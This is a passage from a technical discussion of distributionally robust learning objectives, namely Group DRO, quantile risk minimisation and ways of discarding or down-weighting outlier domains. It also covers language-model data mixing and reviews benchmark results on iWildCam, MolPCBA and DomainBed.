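For a group share of 5% and a trimming share of 1%, the second term alone allows a risk of about $6\sigma$. Another of their theorems shows that, under a similar assumption, the error in the superquantile shrinks as $\sqrt\tau$, and that no method can do better in general.

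*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds the same kind of filtering to a smoother robust objective, which gives more weight to unfavourable distributions without optimising only for the worst one. Its convergence result holds as long as filtering can remove the outliers' effect in large samples.

Li and colleagues, who are sceptical of building on the superquantile, ask that any combined method reduce to ordinary learning with outliers when there is no shift between training and test data, and to ordinary distributionally robust training when there are no outliers. Their own method meets both conditions. It updates the predictor using robust estimates of averages, and its error grows as the square root of the corrupted share of the data. However, it covers only linear predictors with certain convex losses, and only shifts measured by the Wasserstein distance.

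### Discarding whole domains

When the bad data are in one domain, discarding that domain is more natural. Zhai and colleagues suggest that their idea could extend to Group DRO but leave this to future work. The simplest version drops the highest domain risk and minimises the largest of the rest. In the ten-domain problem this gives $\theta = 0$, with a risk of 1 in the nine domains and 8 in the tenth.

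Some guarantee survives. In 2011 Campi and Garatti extended their scenario bound to solutions found after discarding constraints. Suppose that the risks are convex, that there are $d$ variables including the ceiling, and that one discards $r$ of the $m$ domains by any rule, even after looking at their risks. Suppose also that all the discarded domains end up above the final ceiling. Then the probability $V$ that a new domain exceeds the ceiling satisfies

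$$\Pr(V>\varepsilon) \le \binom{r+d-1}{r}\sum_{i=0}^{r+d-1}\binom{m}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{m-i}.$$

With $r = 0$ this is the original bound. The extra factor and the longer sum account for the choice of which domains to discard. In the ten-domain problem $d$ is 2, and discarding the tenth domain raises the bound on $V$ at 95% confidence from 39% to 56%. With 243 domains and the same simple predictor, discarding ten raises it from about 2% to 9%.

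In exchange, the ceiling falls from 4.06 to 1 in the ten-domain problem. The bound limits how often new domains exceed that ceiling, but not by how much. It also assumes that the discarded domains come from the same distribution as future ones. If the discarded domains are corrupted and future ones won't be, the bound is probably too pessimistic.

### Penalising uneven weights

Instead of capping the weights or setting some to zero, one can make it costly to move them away from equality. Cao and colleagues include this option in their objective for a single neuron:

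$$\min_f \max_q \Big\{\sum_e q_e R^e(f) - \nu\, d\big(q, \tfrac1m\mathbf 1\big)\Big\}.$$

The divergence $d$ measures how far the weights are from equal. At $\nu = 0$ the objective is the worst-group objective, and as $\nu$ grows it approaches ERM. A positive $\nu$ also speeds up the algorithm, because the number of steps then grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.

If $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the weights have a simple form. Each $q_e$ is proportional to $\exp(R^e/\nu)$, and the objective becomes

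$$\nu\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_e e^{R^e/\nu}\Big).$$

In the ten-domain problem, $\nu = 0.1$ gives $\theta = 1.66$, $\nu = 1$ gives $\theta = 1.13$ and $\nu = 5$ gives $\theta = 0.47$. The other remedies all gave $\theta = 1$, and matching that requires a $\nu$ of about 1.37.

This penalty is easy to add, but it has no fixed limit on an outlier's weight. Suppose the variance of the tenth domain's labels rises from 4 to 20. With $\nu = 1.37$, that domain's weight becomes almost 1 and the solution moves to 2, the best prediction for the tenth domain alone. Excess risk and the average of the worst two would both still give a solution of 1. The right $\nu$ also depends on the scale of the loss, so a value that works for one dataset may have no effect on another.

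### Minimising a quantile that excludes the outlier

Lowering the quantile takes the least work for anyone already using EQRM. α must be low enough that the suspected outliers' risks rank above the α-quantile. For one outlier among ten domains, this means an α of at most 0.9 with the raw quantile. At 0.9, the solution is the same as discarding the outlier and minimising the largest of the other nine risks, because that risk is the 0.9-quantile.

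Smoothing undoes this unless the bandwidth is robust to outliers. Silverman's rule gives a robust bandwidth only while outliers make up less than about a quarter of the domains. With three outliers among ten domains, the upper quartile, which the rule uses, starts to depend on them. The rule also needs a small positive minimum for the bandwidth, which can otherwise be zero.

A quantile excludes whichever domains have the highest risks at the moment, and these may change during training or from one run to the next, without anyone deciding that any of them is faulty. This is a practical weakness compared with discarding a named domain, such as camera 17, where the team can write down its reason and let others check it.

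### What the tenth domain loses

The table puts the remedies side by side, with the swapped-label example in the last column.

| Objective | $\theta$ | Risk on each of the nine | Risk on the tenth | Probability of the correct diagnosis, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group | 1.75 | 4.06 | 4.06 | 0.50 |
| Largest excess risk | 1.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| Average of the worst two | 1.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
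| Weight penalty, ν = 1.37 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 0.78 |
| ERM | 0.20 | 1.04 | 7.24 | 0.90 |
| Discarding the tenth, or the raw 0.75-quantile | 0.00 | 1.00 | 8.00 | 1.00 |

The objectives fall in nearly the same order for both problems, but the end of the order that is good for one is bad for the other. Suppose that the tenth domain is a real hospital with correct labels and patients who differ from those elsewhere. Discarding it leaves those patients with a risk of 8, higher than under any other objective in the table. Even compared with ERM, discarding it is a poor trade, because it lowers the risk at each of the other nine hospitals by 0.04 and raises the risk at the tenth by 0.76.

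Another objection to discarding is that a group's risk is often high because earlier data collection neglected it. An algorithm that drops the highest risks would then ignore people because too little data had been collected about them. The training loss would also exclude them, so the loss curves could look excellent even if the model performed poorly for them.

The case for discarding the tenth domain is that protecting it greatly raises the risk in the others and may benefit nobody. If a fault added 3.5 to some of its labels, its patients are like those in the other domains, and $\theta = 0$ is best for them too. Their true risk is 1 at $\theta = 0$ and 2 at the supposed compromise of $\theta = 1$. In the example with swapped labels, every remedy that keeps the bad hospital makes the diagnoses less certain in all ten hospitals.

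I think the objection is stronger when the cause is unknown, because excluding people by mistake is worse than an inefficient compromise, and those excluded may have no way to notice. Excess risk is then a reasonable default, since it discounts noise but still counts the interests of people in the tenth domain. Discarding a domain should require evidence of a fault from a source other than the loss, such as a log of the broken camera or a sample of relabelled scans. A domain discarded from training should stay in the evaluation, with corrected labels if possible. But if a corrupted domain stays in training because nobody has time to inspect it, ERM may well be safer than any of the robust objectives.

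### Setting the mixture for a language model

Developers of language models face the same choice when they decide how much text to take from each source. Raw loss is a poor guide because some text is inherently harder to predict. DoReMi (2023) therefore weights text domains by how much the model's loss exceeds a reference model's loss. Zhang and colleagues note that their first method, which estimates baselines before the robust stage, resembles DoReMi. But a reference model may not reach the lowest attainable loss in every domain, so the excess only measures how much worse the new model does than that reference.

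DoReMi sets the domain proportions in advance with a small proxy model. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adjusts them during training. A student model with 3 billion parameters learns from three teachers, one each for mathematics, code and following instructions. The student writes an answer, and the teacher for that domain scores each token by how far the student's probabilities diverge from the teacher's. The average divergence is used as the domain risk, and the domain weights set each teacher's share of the training.

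Chen and colleagues first applied Group DRO directly, with each domain's divergence divided by its level early in training, and found three problems.

- **Noise.** The domain with the highest measured divergence changed 52 times in 145 steps. Leaving aside sudden spikes, the gap between the worst domain and the next was smaller than one standard deviation of the noise on 54% of steps.
- **Spikes.** The divergence for code rose briefly to about 30 times its usual level. Its weight went from 0.30 to 0.56 and stayed high until the end, although code was no longer the worst domain. In accumulated weights like these, the effect of a single spike never fades.
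- **Different scales.** When they used the raw divergence without dividing it, code eventually received all the weight. Instruction following, which had slipped furthest from its own best level, received almost none.

Their method changes the weights in three corresponding ways. It starts from a nominal allocation that favours domains with much left to learn and fast recent progress, and moves this allocation towards equal shares when the differences are within the noise. It limits each new measurement to a fixed factor above or below the recent median, and recomputes the allocation at every update instead of accumulating it. Finally, it shifts the allocation towards domains that have become worse. If $\ell_d$ is the smoothed divergence in domain $d$, $\ell_d^*$ its lowest value so far and $p_d$ the nominal share, the final weight is

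$$q_d \propto p_d\, e^{\eta h_d}, \qquad h_d = \min\Big(\log\frac{\ell_d}{\ell_d^*},\ \log\kappa\Big),$$

apart from a floor that keeps any domain from losing too much. The constant $\eta$ sets the strength of the shift, and $\kappa$ caps it. This combines two of the earlier remedies, a baseline for each domain and a Kullback–Leibler penalty on moving away from a reference allocation.

The student trained this way ranked first on five of six benchmarks, averaged over three runs. On AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, it scored 26.7%, compared with 23.9% for direct Group DRO and 24.8% for the best earlier method. Its other leads were smaller, and on IFBench, a test of unfamiliar instructions, it trailed direct Group DRO by 23.1% to 23.4%. Removing the noise adjustment lowered all six scores, while removing the shift towards worsening domains lowered five and raised the sixth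 by a point. These removal tests used one run each, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of limiting spikes by replaying recorded training data with a single measurement inserted at 64 times its normal value. Forty steps later, the shares were still off by 0.027 without the limit and by 0.002 with it.

Chen and colleagues also corrupted the code teacher from step 30 by adding random noise to its scores, which inflated the measured divergence about 2.5 times. An earlier scheduler that follows learning progress cut code's share to 0.18, while the new method kept it at about 0.33. Thirty steps later, the new method had the lower divergence on code, 0.0164 against 0.0225, and had made more progress on mathematics. Maintaining code's share was the right decision, presumably because the noise averaged to zero and the teacher's scores were still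 right on average. They did not test a consistently wrong teacher, which would be more like the hospital with swapped labels.

Their baseline can also underweight hard domains. It compares each domain with its own best level so far, so a domain that never improved has $h_d = 0$ and gets no extra weight. Its recent progress is also zero, which gives it the smallest nominal share whenever another domain is clearly improving. The floor keeps some training on it, but a skill the student finds hard from the start may get less training than one it learned and then partly lost.

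Cao and colleagues report that a weight update based on their algorithm for the penalised objective shows promise on language-model pre-training benchmarks. The update extrapolates from recent changes in the domain weights rather than in the model's parameters, so the extra memory it needs grows with the number of domains, which is far smaller than the number of parameters.

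## Judging a trained predictor: average, worst and quantile results on benchmarks

To judge how a predictor will do on new domains, we need its risks on domains that weren't used in training. A low training risk, whether a mean, a quantile or a maximum, doesn't show this. Eastwood and colleagues object that benchmarks usually report only the average of these risks, which hides failures in the tail, and they recommend reporting several quantiles as well.

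### What to report

A trained predictor can be judged by computing its risk on each test domain separately, then reporting the mean, the median, one or two upper quantiles and the maximum. Each figure should be accompanied by the number of domains it is based on, and the maximum also by the number of examples in the worst domain. An iWildCam camera trap can contribute one image or thousands, so a risk of 5 on one trap may reflect a serious failure or a single bad photograph.

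Benchmark results should include accuracy as well as risk, because cross-entropy also depends on how confident the wrong predictions are. iWildCam has 182 species, and a classifier that gives each of them the same probability has a risk of ln 182 ≈ 5.20 on every camera trap. Eastwood and colleagues tested nine classifiers on this dataset, and five of them, including ERM and Group DRO, had a risk above 5.20 on their worst trap. Ranking by worst-trap risk alone would therefore place these five below the uniform classifier.

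A quantile also doesn't show which domains are difficult. Two predictors can have the same 0.9-quantile but fail on different camera traps, so it also helps to compare their results on each trap.

### How many domains a tail estimate needs

iWildCam has 48 test traps. If they were random draws, the chance that none of them belonged to the worst 1% of all traps would be $0.99^{48} \approx 62\%$. The true 0.99-quantile is therefore more likely than not to lie above every observed risk, and any figure given for it is really a statement about the one or two worst traps in the sample. A 95% chance of including at least one of the worst 1% takes 299 domains.

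The 0.9-quantile is only slightly better supported. It lies between the tenth-highest and the highest of the 48 risks with about 97% confidence. For ERM, the estimate is 2.73 and this range runs from at least 2.25 to 5.25. Differences between two predictors on the same traps may be more certain, since a hard trap tends to be hard for both.

Datasets with four or six domains have too few to estimate a quantile of a predictor's results across domains. DomainBed, a suite of smaller image datasets, normally holds out one domain, trains on the others and repeats this for each domain in turn. Each trained predictor is therefore tested on only one domain, and the four results for a four-domain dataset come from four different predictors. Even if one predictor could be tested on all four domains, there would be a 66% chance that none of them was in the worst tenth of domains, or 53% with six domains.

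The domains aren't random draws either. PACS, one of the DomainBed datasets, consists of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, chosen because they look different. Eastwood and colleagues therefore report the accuracy on each DomainBed test domain and the averages, but don't compare quantiles.

### New camera traps

The next table shows their results on the 48 iWildCam test traps after training on 243 others. All columns except the last are risks.

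| Method | Mean | Median | 0.75-quantile | 0.9-quantile | Worst trap | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.25 | 2.73 | 5.25 | 30.6 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 2.18 | 3.36 | 5.54 | 22.1 |
| EQRM, α = 0.25 | 2.03 | 2.70 | 3.01 | 3.48 | 5.26 | 11.4 |
| EQRM, α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 1.71 | 2.15 | 4.11 | 33.8 |
| EQRM, α = 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.68 | 1.50 | 2.35 | 5.45 | 31.8 |
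| EQRM, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 1.81 | 4.48 | 32.9 |
| EQRM, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.30 | 2.00 | 3.55 | 30.8 |

With α at 0.5 or above, EQRM had a lower risk than ERM in every column except the worst trap at α = 0.75. The results only loosely support Eastwood and colleagues' claim that training at a given α tends to lower the matching quantile on the test traps. Training at α = 0.9 gave the lowest 0.9-quantile, but also the lowest median and 0.75-quantile. Training at α = 0.25 did poorly even on the 0.25-quantile, which was 0.46, compared with 0.21 at α = 0.75. An objective that can ignore three quarters of the traps seems to leave too little to learn from, which limits how far one can lower α to exclude outliers.

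The worst-trap column looks noisy. As α rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the mean changes smoothly from 1.11 to 0.99, while the maximum rises from 4.11 to 5.45, then falls to 4.48 and 3.55. Eastwood and colleagues don't report the spread between runs for these risks, so I would put little weight on the drop from 5.25 to 3.55.

At α = 0.99, EQRM's risk was about a quarter lower than ERM's, but its macro F1 was almost the same and its accuracy was 71.3% against 71.5%. It seems to have made about as many mistakes as ERM but been less confident in them. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's outputs by a constant before they become probabilities, might give an ERM network part of this reduction in risk with very little computation. At α = 0.5, EQRM's accuracy was higher than ERM's, at 73.5%.

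EQRM has a lower *mean* risk than ERM, which is surprising because ERM is supposed to minimise the mean. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 traps may be an unrepresentative sample, or that the test traps are harder than the training ones. Differences in training may also matter. Every EQRM run started from a finished ERM network, so it had extra training and a newly tuned learning rate. EQRM's batches also drew equally from eight traps, whereas the WILDS code for ERM pools all images by default, so traps with many photographs dominate its loss.

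The objective with α = 0.5 is close to ERM with equal weight on each trap, yet it already reduces mean risk by 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the largest reduction. A useful control would continue ERM from the same network with equal trap weights and the same choice of learning rates. Without it, we can't tell how much of the improvement is due to the quantile.

### Why Group DRO did worse than ERM

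Group DRO is designed to minimise risk on the worst domain, but its risk on the worst new trap was higher than ERM's. That difference, 0.29 on one trap, could easily be due to chance, but the rest of the distribution is hard to explain by chance. Group DRO's median risk was more than twice ERM's and its 0.75-quantile was about the same, so it did much worse on the easier traps and gained almost nothing on the harder ones.

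Group DRO also did worse than ERM on new images from the *training* traps, where its macro F1 was 34.3, compared with 49.8 for ERM, and its accuracy was 66.7%, compared with 77.0%. Moving to new traps lowered ERM's accuracy by 5.5 points and raised Group DRO's by one point. Group DRO's lower accuracy on new traps is therefore unlikely to be mainly the result of those traps being so unlike the training traps that protection against the worst training trap is of no use.

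The reason it was behind is less clear. A few difficult or mislabelled training traps may have received most of the weight. The updates may also have been too noisy. Each batch includes only eight of the 243 traps, so each trap appears in about one batch in 30, and its four images in that batch give a poor estimate of its risk. The settings were also chosen by an overall score on the validation set, following the WILDS guidelines, rather than by worst-trap risk.

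The test results are compatible with all of these explanations. Telling them apart would require the largest training risk under both methods and a record of the domain weights. If Group DRO's largest training risk was clearly below ERM's, the optimisation worked and the objective was a poor choice for this dataset. If it wasn't, the optimisation failed and the result is little evidence about the objective.

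The poor result is not due to a single unlucky run. In figures that Jeong and colleagues take from earlier work, Group DRO's macro F1 on new iWildCam traps averaged 23.9 over three runs, compared with 31.0 for ERM. On the fifth hospital's slides, its accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 70.8% for ERM without pretraining, but the spread between runs was about seven points. The PovertyMap task is to predict wealth from satellite images of new countries. On the worse of its two groups, urban and rural areas, the correlation between predicted and true wealth was 0.39 for Group DRO and 0.45 for ERM.

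When the subgroups were known, Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than ERM, with a mean of 67.4% against 57.6% over the eight subgroup datasets that Jeong and colleagues used.

### Molecules, and a faulty table

OGB-MolPCBA has far more domains than iWildCam and far fewer examples in each. It has 44,930 training domains and 43,793 test domains, with about 3.6 molecules per domain. Mean precision on the test domains was 27.3 for ERM, 22.3 for Group DRO and between 27.1 and 27.4 for EQRM, depending on α. Group DRO's poor result isn't surprising, because with so few molecules per domain, the largest training risk probably comes from a single unusual molecule.

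The test set is large enough to give a meaningful estimate of the 0.99-quantile of risk, with more than 400 domains above it. This quantile was 0.49 for ERM and 0.46 for EQRM at α = 0.99, a small improvement. The risk on the worst domain fell much further, from 16.04 to 7.16. Eastwood and colleagues highlight this reduction, but a few molecules may be responsible for it.

In the thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, which includes the EQRM work as a chapter, Robey (2024) claims state-of-the-art generalisation in molecular identification. Since EQRM and ERM are level on mean precision, any such claim for EQRM on this dataset has to rest on tail performance.

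The 2022 paper's table of risks for these molecules also contains an error. Its quantiles for Group DRO and for invariant risk minimisation are the same as in the iWildCam table, and they contradict the means printed beside them. For Group DRO, the table gives a 0.25-quantile of 0.68 and a mean of 0.21, but if three quarters of the domains had a risk of at least 0.68, the mean would be at least 0.51.

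The row for CORAL, a method that aligns the means and covariances of the network's features across domains, has the same problem. Its quantiles imply a mean of at least 0.4, but the table gives 0.055. These three rows can't be used as evidence about tail risk. The rows for ERM and EQRM don't have this conflict, and the precision figures come from a separate table.

### DomainBed

The figures below are accuracies in per cent, averaged over the choice of test domain. In all rows but the last, the researchers selected models by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. For the last row they used held-out data from the test domain, which nobody has in practice.

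| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | EQRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.5 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 78.8 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 84.4 | 86.5 | 86.2 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 66.0 | 67.5 | 68.7 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 43.2 | 47.8 | 47.6 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 33.3 | 41.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 63.3 | 60.9 | 64.1 | 64.6 |
| Average, selected on the test domain | 65.0 | 63.3 | 65.1 | 65.6 |

(Group DRO's five scores actually average 60.7, so the printed 60.9 is probably a slip.)

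EQRM is 0.8 points ahead of ERM and 0.5 behind CORAL, which doesn't use a robust objective. On the hardest test domain in each dataset, the averages are 48.8% for ERM, 48.0% for Group DRO, 50.4% for EQRM and 50.5% for CORAL. So Group DRO has no advantage on the hardest domains either, though each of these averages combines results from five different predictors.

More than half of Group DRO's deficit comes from DomainNet, which has six domains: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs and sketches. When infographics were held out for testing, Group DRO's accuracy was 7% lower than ERM's in relative terms (17.5% against 18.8%). When any other domain was held out, so that infographics were in the training set, it was 13% to 28% lower.

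We would expect this if infographics, on which every method does badly, dominate training whenever they are present. The evidence is only suggestive, because each comparison also changes the test domain. V-REx, which also puts extra weight on high-risk domains, scored a similar 33.6% on DomainNet.

EQRM's small lead is weak evidence about the effect of the quantile objective. Its runs drew α at random between 0.5 and 0.99, so the scores don't correspond to any single value of α. The runs also began with a stage of ERM at a higher learning rate, and ERM alone might have improved with the same drop in learning rate. Eastwood and colleagues copied the other methods' scores from DomainBed's 2020 tables instead of rerunning the methods.

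All the EQRM results here come from the people who proposed the method. Jeong and colleagues don't include EQRM in their comparisons, so an independent evaluation would be useful.

### Choosing which model to keep

How researchers choose among trained models can matter more than the training method. On TerraIncognita, which uses four of the camera locations from Beery and colleagues' photographs, EQRM led ERM by 1.7 points when the researchers selected models on the training domains. Selecting on the test domain raised ERM by 6.9 points and EQRM by 4.4, which put ERM ahead by 0.8. Group DRO gained 9.2 points and came within a point of ERM. On DomainNet, by contrast, the selection method hardly changed Group DRO's score, so the problem there must lie in the training.

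No rule that uses only the training domains can always find the best model, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*. If two saved versions of a network disagree on an input, one possible test domain contains only that input with the label the first version predicts, and another contains only that input with the label the second version predicts. The training data are the same in both cases, so a rule that picks the right version for one domain picks the wrong one for the other. Any useful rule therefore depends on an assumption about how new domains resemble the training domains.

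Liu and colleagues then compared rules for selecting a checkpoint on 540 new DomainBed runs with five training methods, including ERM and Group DRO but not EQRM. Each run saved 51 checkpoints. The usual rule is to pick the checkpoint with the highest mean accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. Their rule is to pick, from all checkpoints within half a point of that accuracy, the one with the most reliable probabilities, measured by cross-entropy and calibration error (the mismatch between confidence and accuracy).

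The rule lowered mean test risk by 0.030 (95% interval 0.012 to 0.048) on the 360 runs not used to develop it. Mean accuracy rose by 0.21 points, but the interval for this includes zero, and in 14% of all 540 runs the new choice lowered accuracy by at least a point. The gains are small, but they require no extra training.

When Liu and colleagues selected checkpoints by calibration error alone, without the accuracy condition, they got the starting checkpoint, from before any training on the dataset, in about 95% of OfficeHome runs. A network that is unsure about everything can be well calibrated, so this checkpoint could have a low calibration error even though its test accuracy was around 2%.

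Selection by the worst validation domain can fail in the same way. Suppose a team removes the hospital with swapped labels from the training data but forgets to remove it from the validation data. On that hospital's data, a model that gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.99 has a risk of 4.61. A model that gives it 0.9 has a risk of 2.30, and an untrained one that gives it 0.5 has a risk of 0.69. The rule therefore selects the untrained model, and within a single training run it would tend to select one of the earliest checkpoints.

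The damage is more gradual when the rule chooses α. In the ten-domain problem, where the tenth domain is the outlier, Gaussian EQRM gives the following solutions.

| α | Solution θ | Risk on each of the nine | Risk on the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.04 | 7.24 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 1.39 | 5.89 |
| 0.9 | 1.01 | 2.02 | 4.98 |
| 0.99 | 1.67 | 3.79 | 4.11 |

If the validation data have the same outlier, the rule selects α = 0.99, which gives the smallest worst-domain risk, 4.11. Its solution is close to the worst-group solution of 1.75. The team chose EQRM so that one domain wouldn't decide the result, but with this selection rule the outlier domain does. Selecting by median validation risk would give α = 0.5.

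Accuracy on the worst domain is a noisy criterion even when all the data are sound. Suppose there are three training domains with 1,000 validation images each, and 51 checkpoints to choose from. By the bound that Liu and colleagues use, the measured mean accuracy over the three domains is within 3.6 percentage points of its true value for all 51 checkpoints at once, with 95% confidence. A worst-domain rule needs a bound on the accuracy in each domain separately, and the same kind of bound then gives a margin of 6.6 points.

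For known subgroups with sound labels, selecting by the worst group is still sensible, and it made a large difference in the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues. For unseen domains, a safer rule, modelled on that of Liu and colleagues, would keep the models whose mean validation risk is close to the best and rank them by an upper quantile. With iWildCam's 32 validation traps, the raw 0.9-quantile leaves out the three highest risks. Somebody should look at the photographs from those three traps before relying on this quantile, in case they are merely difficult.
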